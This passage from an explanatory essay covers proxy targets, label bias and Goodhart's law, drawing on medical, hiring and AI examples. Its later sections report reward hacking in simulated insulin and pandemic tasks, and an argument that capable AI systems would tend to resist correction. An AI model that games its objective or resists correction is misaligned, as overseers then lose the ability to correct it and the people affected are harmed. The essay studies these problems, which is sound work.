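Hospitals face the same difficulty with treatments. They can record how a patient fared after surgery but not how they would have fared without it. If surgeons chose patients partly because they looked less frail, and nobody recorded frailty, comparing people who had the operation with people who did not will make the operation look more effective than it is. The call centre could get a fairer sample by hiring some applicants at random, but its managers might well refuse.

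### High risk and likely benefit

Even a perfect forecast of who will fall ill may be the wrong guide to who should get help. Let $Y(0)$ be 1 if a patient would need emergency admission next year without extra nursing visits and 0 if not, and let $Y(1)$ be the same with the visits. A risk model estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X=x]$. A hospital that wants to prevent admissions needs the reduction that the visits would bring about,

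$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X=x].$$

Suppose the visits would lower one patient's chance of admission from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 10%. A ranking by risk puts the first patient ahead, although the visits would reduce the second patient's risk by four times as much. Hospitals often assume that the patients with the greatest needs will also benefit most. This lets them predict who will be admitted instead of estimating how much each patient would benefit, which is harder, but they should check the assumption.

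Employers can make the same mistake. If a call centre predicts which employees will resign and offers retention bonuses to those most likely to leave, it may spend most of the money on people who have already accepted other jobs.

### Outcomes under equal care

The recorded target can also differ from the goal even if every label is correct. In 1995 Rich Caruana, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team that wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. He trained a neural network on patients' records to predict death. It had an AUC of 0.86, which means that 86% of the time it would give a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived. But another program trained on the same data learned the strange rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die.

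The rule accurately described the records. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have taken away the treatment that made the prediction accurate.

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses this case to define target specification bias. It arises when the target variable in the data does not match the one that decision-makers have in mind. Nobody had miscounted the deaths. But the doctors wanted to know how likely patients would be to die if they all got the same care, and the records showed how many died under the care they actually got. A patient's condition affects the outcome both directly and through the treatment the doctors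 choose, and the model cannot tell these two routes apart unless someone builds it to. In symbols, with $i$ standing for a type of care,

$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_i P(i \mid x)\, P(\text{death} \mid x, i).$$

Giving higher-risk patients more intensive care can make them look safer in the records. Suppose, hypothetically, that asthmatics with pneumonia die 20% of the time on an ordinary ward and 6% of the time in intensive care, while other pneumonia patients die 10% and 5% of the time. If 90% of the asthmatics and 10% of the others go to intensive care, the overall death rates are 7.4% for asthmatics and 9.5% for the others, even though asthmatics are at greater risk in either place.

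Tal argues that developers should report accuracy against the outcome decision-makers want to predict, even though agreement with the recorded labels is easier to measure. This is sound advice but hard to follow, because nobody has observed how patients would fare under equal care. Estimating this takes assumptions about why doctors chose each treatment. Someone also has to choose which care to assume for everyone, since patients may rank differently by their risk if all stayed at home than by their risk if all had a hospital bed.

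At the call centre, unequal training could have the same effect as unequal care. If managers worry about recruits from one agency and assign them all to the best trainer, those recruits may earn high scores. A model trained on those scores would then favour the agency's recruits, but their advantage would disappear once they trained with everybody else.

### The health-cost algorithm

Outsiders rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs, label and predictions together with what later happened to the people it scored. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to all four for a product that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply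 such tools to about 200 million people a year.

The sample included 6,079 insured primary-care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all treated at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, which included diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

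The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

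This happened because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. A smaller share of that spending went to surgery and specialists, and a larger share to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. In the notation above, $Y$ was cost and $Y^*$ was health need, and the difference between them depended on race. The algorithm could infer enough of that difference from the claims data without being given patients' race.

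Cost has good face validity as a measure of need, because sick people do cost more on average. Its content validity is poor, since costs reflect access to care as well as health. The gap in illness between patients with equal scores counts against its predictive validity. Jacobs and Wallach also see a failure of discriminant validity, because the share of Black patients selected was lower than they would have expected given how much worse Black Americans' health is on average.

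To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm could hardly match that, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year that an algorithm would have to predict.

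A second exercise gives a better idea of what an algorithm could achieve. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. They used the same method for each, excluded race as an input, and varied only the label the model was trained to predict: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

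| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Each model did best on its own label, as expected, but the differences were modest. If a hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies had switched its label from total cost to chronic conditions, the share of avoidable costs would have fallen only from 18.7% to 18.2%, while the Black share of the group would have nearly doubled.

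Doctors could see the patients' records, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled people at random from each level of risk score, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have made it 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who could join, so the doctors were not responsible for all of this.

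The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. With the original label, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With the new label, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

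Changing only the label removed most of the bias, which is strong evidence that the label caused most of it. But the number of chronic conditions is also a flawed label. A hospital can record a condition only after someone has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. If this happens more often to Black patients, the true gap was even larger than the study found. A count also gives mild and severe illnesses the same weight, and it doesn't show who would benefit most from a nurse's help.

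### When more information makes things worse

Many builders of predictive models believe that extra data can only help, because a good algorithm will ignore whatever is useless. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this fails when the label is biased. Let $X$ be the features a model already has, and $Z$ an extra one. Let $\hat Y_X$ and $\hat Y_{X,Z}$ be the best predictions of the recorded outcome without and with $Z$. Their theorem, slightly rearranged, is

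$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y^*)^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat Y_X-Y^*)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y_{X,Z}\mid X)\bigr]-2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z},Y^*\mid X)\bigr].$$

The left side is the amount by which adding $Z$ worsens predictions of $Y^*$, the outcome people want. On the right, the variance measures how far $Z$ moves the predictions for people who are otherwise alike, and it cannot be negative. The covariance measures how well those movements follow $Y^*$. An extra feature therefore worsens predictions if it moves them a lot but has little to do with $Y^*$, or if it moves them in the wrong direction.

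Past spending may be such a feature in health care. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one lives next to a clinic and the other lives two hours from the nearest one. The first probably spent more last year and will probably spend more next year. A model that uses past spending will predict next year's costs better, and will therefore wrongly rank the patient near the clinic as needing more help.

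To test the idea, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the public version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, which contains artificial records with statistical patterns similar to those in the original. They trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race, while the other used only the 128 that described patients' current health. However many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions in the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

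This may help organisations that cannot get a better label, but it is difficult to apply. Calculating the covariance term requires knowing $Y^*$, so organisations usually have to decide whether to drop a feature based on a theory of how the label came about. The researchers suggest measuring the wanted outcome for a small group of people, even if there are too few to train a model. At the call centre, trained assessors could grade recorded calls from a hundred employees without knowing whose calls they were. If dropping applicants' universities from the model made it worse at predicting supervisors' scores but better at predicting the assessors' grades, the centre would have good reason to drop them.

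### A test for predicting the wrong thing

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives a statistical test for discriminant validity, one of the seven aspects of validity. The test applies to models that predict yes-or-no outcomes and doesn't require observing $Y^*$. The user picks one or more acceptable proxies for $Y^*$ and one outcome that the model should not be predicting, such as race. The test then checks whether the model's score predicts the acceptable proxies better than it predicts that outcome.

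The procedure first fits a separate curve for each outcome to convert the score into a probability. It then measures the probability's error for each person and each outcome, and ranks the errors. The model passes if its errors for the unacceptable outcome are larger than chance would explain. Passing is evidence that the model is not mainly predicting the wrong thing. Failing is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

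Coston tried this test on a model that used law-school applicants' admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The three acceptable proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of applicants. A version trained to hide race from its predictions also failed.

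The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of applicants in these data were white. Guessing a 93% chance of being white for everybody would be nearly right for almost everybody, and there is no such easy guess for whether someone's grades are above the median. Coston's conversion into probabilities does not remove this advantage, since even a score that carried no information would leave race with a smaller error than grades for almost every white applicant. AUC is better evidence than the count of best-predicted outcomes because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome the model was built to predict. For gender it was 0.50, which is no better than chance. The worry about race therefore seems justified.

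A model can also pass the test and still be bad. A model of reoffending might predict arrests better than it predicts race, but users still wouldn't know whether arrests are a good measure of crime. Coston presents the test as one check among several, and thinks developers should reconsider their choice of target if the model keeps failing. Repeatedly adjusting the model until it passes would defeat the purpose of the test.

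### Labels for a good hire

An employer that wants to train a hiring model probably has records of whom it hired, how supervisors rated them and how long they stayed. Any of these could serve as the label, but each has a different flaw.

Past hiring decisions exist for all 2,000 applicants, so using them as the target avoids the problem of selective labels. But the model then predicts only what recruiters would have done. Coston recalls two well-known failures. Amazon's recruiting algorithm penalised applications from women's colleges. St George's, a medical school, withdrew an admissions algorithm that had learned from past decisions to screen out women and members of racial minorities. A model that copies recruiters perfectly may save them time, but there is no reason to expect it to choose better employees than they would.

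Supervisors' ratings are closer to job performance, but they exist only for people who were hired. Some supervisors are also stricter than others, and subtracting each supervisor's average rating partly corrects for this. The correction doesn't help when a supervisor is strict only with some employees, and it underrates the members of a team that really is the best.

Retention, or how long an employee stays, looks more objective because payroll records the dates exactly. But it has a similar weakness to medical cost, which hospitals also record accurately. How long people stay depends partly on how the employer treats them and on what other jobs they could get. Someone who does brilliant work for two years and leaves for a promotion elsewhere gets a worse label than a mediocre employee who stays because nobody else would hire them. If mothers leave the call centre more often because its shifts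 clash with school hours, a retention model may learn to rank women lower, even though the managers could have changed the shifts. The managers probably want to know how long each applicant would stay if the working conditions suited all of them equally well, but payroll has no record of that.

The call centre could copy Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment by training one model on each label and comparing the lists of forty. It would need to pool many years of records, since it hires so few people at a time. The choice of label would hardly matter if the lists were nearly the same, but otherwise the managers would have to decide which list they could defend. Passi and Barocas note that an employer can sometimes find a target that serves the business just as well and excludes fewer people from a protected group, and this comparison is one way to look for one. However, the health researchers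 could judge their lists against laboratory results and diagnoses, which they had for every patient, while the call centre has nothing similar unless it pays someone to grade the calls.

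## Why harder optimisation separates the proxy from the goal

Suppose the call centre does pay someone to grade the calls, and its supervisors' scores agree with the grades fairly well across ordinary employees. Ranking applicants by their predicted scores may still be unsafe. The agreement may be much weaker among the very highest scorers, whom the company wants to hire, and it may disappear once the company starts changing things to raise the scores.

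Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England and described this problem in monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can separate it from the goal. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In extremal Goodhart, the measure relates to the goal differently at extreme values than at ordinary ones. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. These three can happen even when everyone is honest. In adversarial Goodhart, people exploit the measure for their own ends, as applicants and hospitals sometimes do.

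### Choosing the top scorers

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional Goodhart with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest people are rarely the best players. Similarly, an applicant with an outstanding interview score is probably good and was probably also lucky on the day.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the measure $M$ and the goal $G$ are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $r$ be their correlation. Someone who scores $m$ on the measure then has an expected value of $rm$ on the goal. If a company takes everyone who scores above a cutoff $c$, the averages are

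$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid M>c] = \frac{\phi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[G \mid M>c] = r\,\frac{\phi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)},$$

where $\phi(c)$ is the height of the bell curve at $c$ and $1-\Phi(c)$ is the share of people above it. For the top 1%, $c$ is about 2.33 and the average score is about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean.

Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, provide a realistic value for $r$. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates that interview scores have an average correlation of 0.42 with job performance, the highest of the selection methods it reviewed. An employer who hires the top 1% of scorers therefore gains about 0.42 × 2.67 = 1.12 standard deviations of performance. The table shows what happens as the employer becomes choosier.

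| Share of applicants selected | Average interview score | Average job performance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.74 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.12 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.41 |

Harder selection still improves performance, but the gap between score and performance grows from about half a standard deviation to about two. The call centre, which takes 40 of its 2,000 applicants, would hire people with an average score of 2.42 and an average performance of 1.02.

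Among the top 1% of candidates by interview score, the correlation between score and performance also falls, from 0.42 to about 0.14, because their scores are all similar. A company that checked its interviews only on the people it hired might conclude that they were almost useless, even though they had raised performance by more than a standard deviation. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that, for normal distributions, this correlation goes to zero as selection gets harder, but extremely slowly. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extend the result to measures whose errors are correlated with the goal, and call the situation "benign" because the goal keeps improving.

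The figure of 1.12 relies on a correlation of 0.42, which is an average over many studies. According to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, the correlation varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.19, and about one setting in ten should have a value below 0.18. At 0.18, taking the top 1% would gain only 0.48. Sackett and colleagues also correct the correlation for random error in the performance measure, which often comes from supervisors' ratings. They cannot correct for whatever those ratings leave out or for a prejudice that supervisors share, so the gain in what the employer really wants may be smaller.

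Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to beat. Both are right, because an employer cannot remove the gap between scores and job performance but can predict it. Multiplying each score by its correlation with performance gives a forecast that accounts for the gap, and this can change the ranking when some applicants' scores are more reliable than others'. Suppose one applicant scores 3.0 in a short interview with a correlation of 0.42, and another scores 2.5 in a longer one with a correlation of 0.55. The forecasts are 1.26 and 1.38, so the employer should prefer the applicant with the lower score.

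### When errors have heavy tails

Under the normal model, very large errors are so rare that an extreme score usually reflects some real ability. Errors have heavy tails if the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as $x$ grows. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error.

Suppose 2,000 applicants take a test that measures ability perfectly, except that a software fault adds ten standard deviations to four randomly chosen scores. If the company hires the top 40, it gets those four people and the 36 best of the rest, and their average ability is about 2.2 standard deviations above the applicant mean. If it hires only the top four, it gets just the people with inflated scores, whose expected ability is average, so it does no better than hiring at random.

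Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this, assuming that the error is independent of the goal. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, raising the cutoff eventually brings the average value of the goal among the selected options back to the average for all options. If the error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the average among the selected options rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a goal that ranges from 0 to 1 with an error that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern. As selection gets harder, the average value of the goal among the selected options first rises and then drops sharply back towards the overall average. They calculate that, in such a case, even a measure that has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal should not be used to select fewer than the top 14%.

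Selection can do worse than choosing at random only if the proxy's errors depend on the goal. Suppose small hospitals give slightly worse care than large ones, and their survival rates vary more because they treat fewer patients. Some small hospitals will then have very high survival rates by luck, so a patient who picks from the very top of a survival ranking may end up with worse care than one who picks at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme version, in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors and the goal falls without limit as selection gets harder. Each option's error still averages zero and has the same variance, so an ordinary check of the proxy's accuracy might miss the problem.

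There is little evidence on how often real objectives have such errors. Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from one language model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. This suggests light-tailed errors but does not prove them, because the researchers could see only the scores, not the errors. A supervisor's score from one to five can't contain an enormous error. Medical spending is more likely to contain one, because a single transplant can cost more than many years of ordinary care. A hospital that offered extra nursing only to the few patients with last year's highest bills might mostly find people who had needed one expensive operation.

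### When extreme cases follow different rules

A measure can also fail at the extremes without any random error. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. Anyone who used ordinary days to work out how damage depends on the reading would underestimate the damage in a hurricane.

A call centre could make this mistake with the length of calls. Suppose that current staff average between four and eight minutes per call, and the quicker ones give better service because they know the answers. A model trained on their records learns to score shorter calls higher. If a large number of applicants take a trial shift, the one with the shortest calls might average 50 seconds, perhaps because they misunderstand most questions and end the call early, without meaning to cheat. The model would score this applicant highest because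 it has no data on anyone so quick and extends a straight-line trend to call lengths where it no longer holds.

*Embedded Agency* notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind. An employer can estimate a correlation from existing records and predict how much of a high score is luck. But those records contain few or no extreme cases, so the employer may be unable to tell from them that the relationship changes at the extremes.

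### Acting on the measure

Causal Goodhart arises when the company tries to change people instead of just choosing among them. Suppose that employees with a customer-service certificate do better work only because conscientious people are more likely to take the course. The company could then sensibly prefer applicants who have the certificate, but paying for all employees to get one would not improve their work.

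*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are usually long, so a reward model could learn to favour length. Training a language model to score highly on it would then produce longer answers that were no better.

In medicine this mistake can kill people. Doctors in the 1980s knew that patients who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppressed the extra beats, believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Its researchers first gave patients the drugs to find those whose extra beats they suppressed, then randomly assigned 1,498 such patients to take one of the drugs or a placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors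 which. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Echt et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 1991).

The trial had picked people whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so the measure had improved in the patients who died as well as in those who lived. Heart-rhythm problems caused 43 deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group, so the drugs increased the kind of death that doctors had hoped to prevent. The usual explanation is that extra beats are largely a sign of damaged heart muscle. The drugs removed the sign without repairing the muscle, and they also slowed electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm where there is scarring. An AI system would still have been right to use extra beats to predict who would die, but rewarding it for suppressing them would have taught it to prescribe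 a harmful drug.

A later trial, ACCORD, tested blood sugar targets in type 2 diabetes. Doctors track blood sugar with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has sugar attached, which reflects the average level over about three months. People with lower HbA1c tend to have fewer heart attacks, so it seemed reasonable to lower it to the level of people without diabetes. ACCORD randomly assigned 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease to an intensive target, below 6.0%, or a standard target, between 7.0% and 7.9%. Within a year, median HbA1c had fallen from 8.1% to 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early, after an average of 3.5 years, because 257 of the 5,128 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 of the 5,123 in the standard group.

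ACCORD is weaker evidence than CAST. The estimated increase in the death rate was 22%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1% to 46%. The intensive group also had fewer non-fatal heart attacks, so lowering blood sugar had some of the benefit doctors expected. In another large trial, ADVANCE, doctors lowered HbA1c more gradually to about 6.5% and saw no increase in deaths.

Nobody has established why more patients died under intensive treatment in ACCORD. Dangerously low blood sugar was more common in that group, but later analyses did not find that it explained the extra deaths. Those deaths occurred mostly among patients whose blood sugar stayed high despite the treatment, which counts against the simple extremal explanation that a very low HbA1c is itself deadly. The harm may have come from trying hard to reach the target in patients who responded poorly.

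### What happens to whatever the objective omits

CAST's researchers could count deaths because death was something everyone had thought of. Other losses are easier to overlook. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's informal warning about whatever an objective omits into a theorem. Their model makes the following assumptions:

1. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. A utility function $U(s)$ gives the value of each state $s$.
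2. The system's objective depends on only some of these attributes, and rises with each of them.
3. The attributes compete for limited resources. A state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute.
4. The system keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as it can get, or grows without limit.
5. Nobody stops the system or changes its objective along the way.

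The model also gives each attribute a minimum value. If the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. That would increase the objective, so the state could not be final. This happens as long as the system has another use for the resources, even though its objective does not reward lowering the omitted attribute.

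This alone does not show that the person ends up worse off, since the gains could outweigh the losses. The main theorem gives a condition under which they do not. Loosely, the condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, when utility and resource use are sums over the attributes, each attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses as it increases, and the resources it uses never become negligible. If the condition holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation will eventually push the person's utility below any given level. The condition is also necessary for this to be true of every incomplete objective.

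Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a social media feed whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, the system will at first move towards that state and raise utility. But it will continue until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, for a total of about 14.1, which is worse than where it started.

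The loss in this example is fairly small because diversity and well-being do not fall below zero. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarised its theorem roughly as showing that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if arbitrarily bad states exist. That is a little unfair, since the theorem also identifies when the agent will end up in those states. But NeurIPS's overall assessment also includes a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings, and several of the assumptions do often fail.

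The third assumption fails when an attribute left out of the objective helps produce one that is included. If a call centre's scheduling system maximises sales and exhausted staff sell less, the system will protect their rest, but only as far as rest increases sales. The fourth assumption fails for the call centre's hiring model, which cannot keep trading kindness for speed indefinitely because it can only choose 40 people from a fixed list of 2,000. Laws and professional rules also set minimum values for some attributes, such as staffing levels on a ward.

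The fifth assumption fails whenever managers notice a problem and change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes to the objective can make the outcome better than the starting point if the system works slowly enough and does not waste resources. The assumption is more realistic when nobody records the omitted attribute, because then nobody will notice it falling. The first assumption is doubtful because people with incomplete preferences, like the patient who could not rank chemotherapy against going home, have no single utility function that the theorem could apply to.

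The theorem therefore applies best to a system that controls many things, runs for a long time and has an objective that omits something nobody monitors. A treatment policy in intensive care comes closer to this than a ranking of job applicants.

### Simulated patients and epidemics

In a simulation, researchers can define both a proxy and a "true" reward, let a system optimise the proxy, and see what happens to the true reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt did this with small neural networks in an early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Their four tasks included giving insulin to patients with diabetes and setting pandemic restrictions. In one version of the pandemic task, the true reward covered health, the economy and the political damage from restrictions, but the proxy left out the political damage.

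They then varied how capable the systems were, for example by changing the size of the network or the length of training. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, quotes their main finding that more capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some tasks, the true reward dropped suddenly once the systems passed a certain level of capability, so tests on weaker systems would have given little warning.

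In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan returned to the same two medical tasks to explain how a proxy that looks sound can still fail. They call a proxy correlated if it tends to rise and fall with the true reward in the situations an existing policy encounters, such as those produced by current medical practice. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that makes the true reward lower than under the existing policy.

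In the diabetes simulation, the true reward measured the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritised low treatment costs. A policy can do well on this proxy by giving too little insulin. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy again left out political cost. Both proxies were correlated with the true reward under the existing policy, but in both tasks, optimising the proxy without restraint produced a lower true reward than the existing policy did. The correlation held in the situations that the existing policy led to, and the new policy led to different ones. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose penalising a system for straying too far from familiar situations, which is one of several possible ways to limit optimisation.

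These experiments show that the problem occurs in trained systems as well as in theorems. They are weaker evidence of how common it is, because the researchers chose proxies they expected might fail. The "true" rewards are also formulas that somebody wrote. A real government would have to decide how much political cost matters before it could tell whether a policy had gone wrong.

### Predicting the breaking point

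Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance at what point optimisation that helps at first will start to do harm. They are writing about general-purpose AI systems such as large language models, but most of their argument applies to any objective.

Maier and colleagues start from the claim that a trained system never does exactly what people want. The written objective is only a proxy for the goal, and training does not satisfy even that objective perfectly, because data, computing power and the model itself are all limited. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka showed that whether the resulting discrepancy becomes harmful under strong optimisation depends on the tail of its distribution. Knowing that tail would require stating the goal mathematically, and anyone who could do that would have used the goal as the objective. Maier and colleagues conclude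 that developers cannot know in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, that harm is a plausible default if optimisation continues, and that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on it. They add that a capable system in this position would tend to resist correction, which could lead to an irreversible loss of control.

The conclusion about the breaking point is largely convincing. Doctors in the 1980s could not have learned from any amount of data on extra heartbeats that suppressing them would more than double the death rate. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found also make it risky to extrapolate from weaker systems.

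The claim that harm is the default is less well supported. Maier and colleagues say that avoiding harm requires the error, meaning the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal, to have a thinner tail than the goal, though they acknowledge that the underlying results cover only specific families of distributions. The structured interview is a counterexample within one of those families. If an interview score is performance plus an independent normal error, a correlation of 0.42 implies that the error's standard deviation is $\sqrt{1/0.42^2-1}$, or about 2.2 times that of performance. The error therefore has the thicker tail, yet harder selection keeps improving performance. Harder selection generally causes harm, rather than a shrinking or vanishing benefit, only if the error depends on the goal in an unfavourable way. This may well happen in complicated systems, where an optimiser can sacrifice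 many things that the objective omits, but the tail results alone do not show that it usually will.

People can often measure a goal they cannot write as a formula. Nobody has an equation for good heart care, but the CAST trial could count deaths, and the count gave clear evidence that the treatment had passed the point where optimising the proxy stops serving the goal. That evidence came too late for the patients who died during the trial, and such evidence would be no use against a system that people could no longer stop. For most systems in hiring and medicine, though, a trial can detect failures that theory cannot predict.

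Nobody can be sure that a proposed limit comes before the breaking point without knowing where that point is. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model. Either would probably reduce the risk, but the size of the margin would be a guess until someone measured the goal itself. To start measuring the goal, the call centre could hire a few applicants from further down its ranking and compare their graded calls with those of its top scorers.

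## How job applicants respond to automated screening

That comparison would show how well the ranking works today, but it might work less well once applicants learn what it rewards and change what they send in. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because pupils with more books tend to do better. Parents who hear about this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads, and the number stops being a good guide to who will do well.

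Strategic classification treats this as a game with two moves. First, an employer publishes a rule $f$, which gives each application either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Then an applicant whose original application is $x$ can change it to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, and chooses

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_y \,\bigl[f(y) - c(x,y)\bigr].$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection on this scale, so applicants make a change only if it gets them accepted and costs less than 2. The employer wants to make $h(x)$, the right decision for the original application, but sees only the changed application. Its payoff is the probability that $f(\Delta(x)) = h(x)$. The employer moves first, so it can take applicants' responses into account when choosing a rule.

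*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a small example of this, adapted here to the call centre with a few invented details. Suppose the centre screens its 2,000 applicants with a test scored from 0 to 99. Without coaching, 20 applicants would get each score, and the applicants who would score 50 or more are the ones who can do the job. Passing is worth $250 to an applicant and coaching costs $100 a point, so applicants will buy two points at most. Coaching doesn't make anyone better at the job.

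If the centre announces a pass mark of 50, the 40 applicants at 48 and 49 buy enough coaching to reach it. If it announces 52 instead, those 40 give up because they would need three or four more points. But the 40 applicants at 50 and 51, who were already qualified, now have to buy coaching to pass. The centre's decisions are all correct again, but qualified applicants have spent $6,000 on coaching that benefits nobody.

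Raising the pass mark works less well if coaching costs some applicants more than others, for example because they would have to take unpaid time off. Suppose coaching would cost half the applicants at each score $300 a point, which is more than passing is worth to them.

| Pass mark | Errors if everyone pays $100 a point | Errors if half pay $300 a point |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 unqualified people pass | 20 unqualified people pass |
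| 51 | 20 unqualified people pass | 10 unqualified people pass, 10 qualified people fail |
| 52 | None | 20 qualified people fail |

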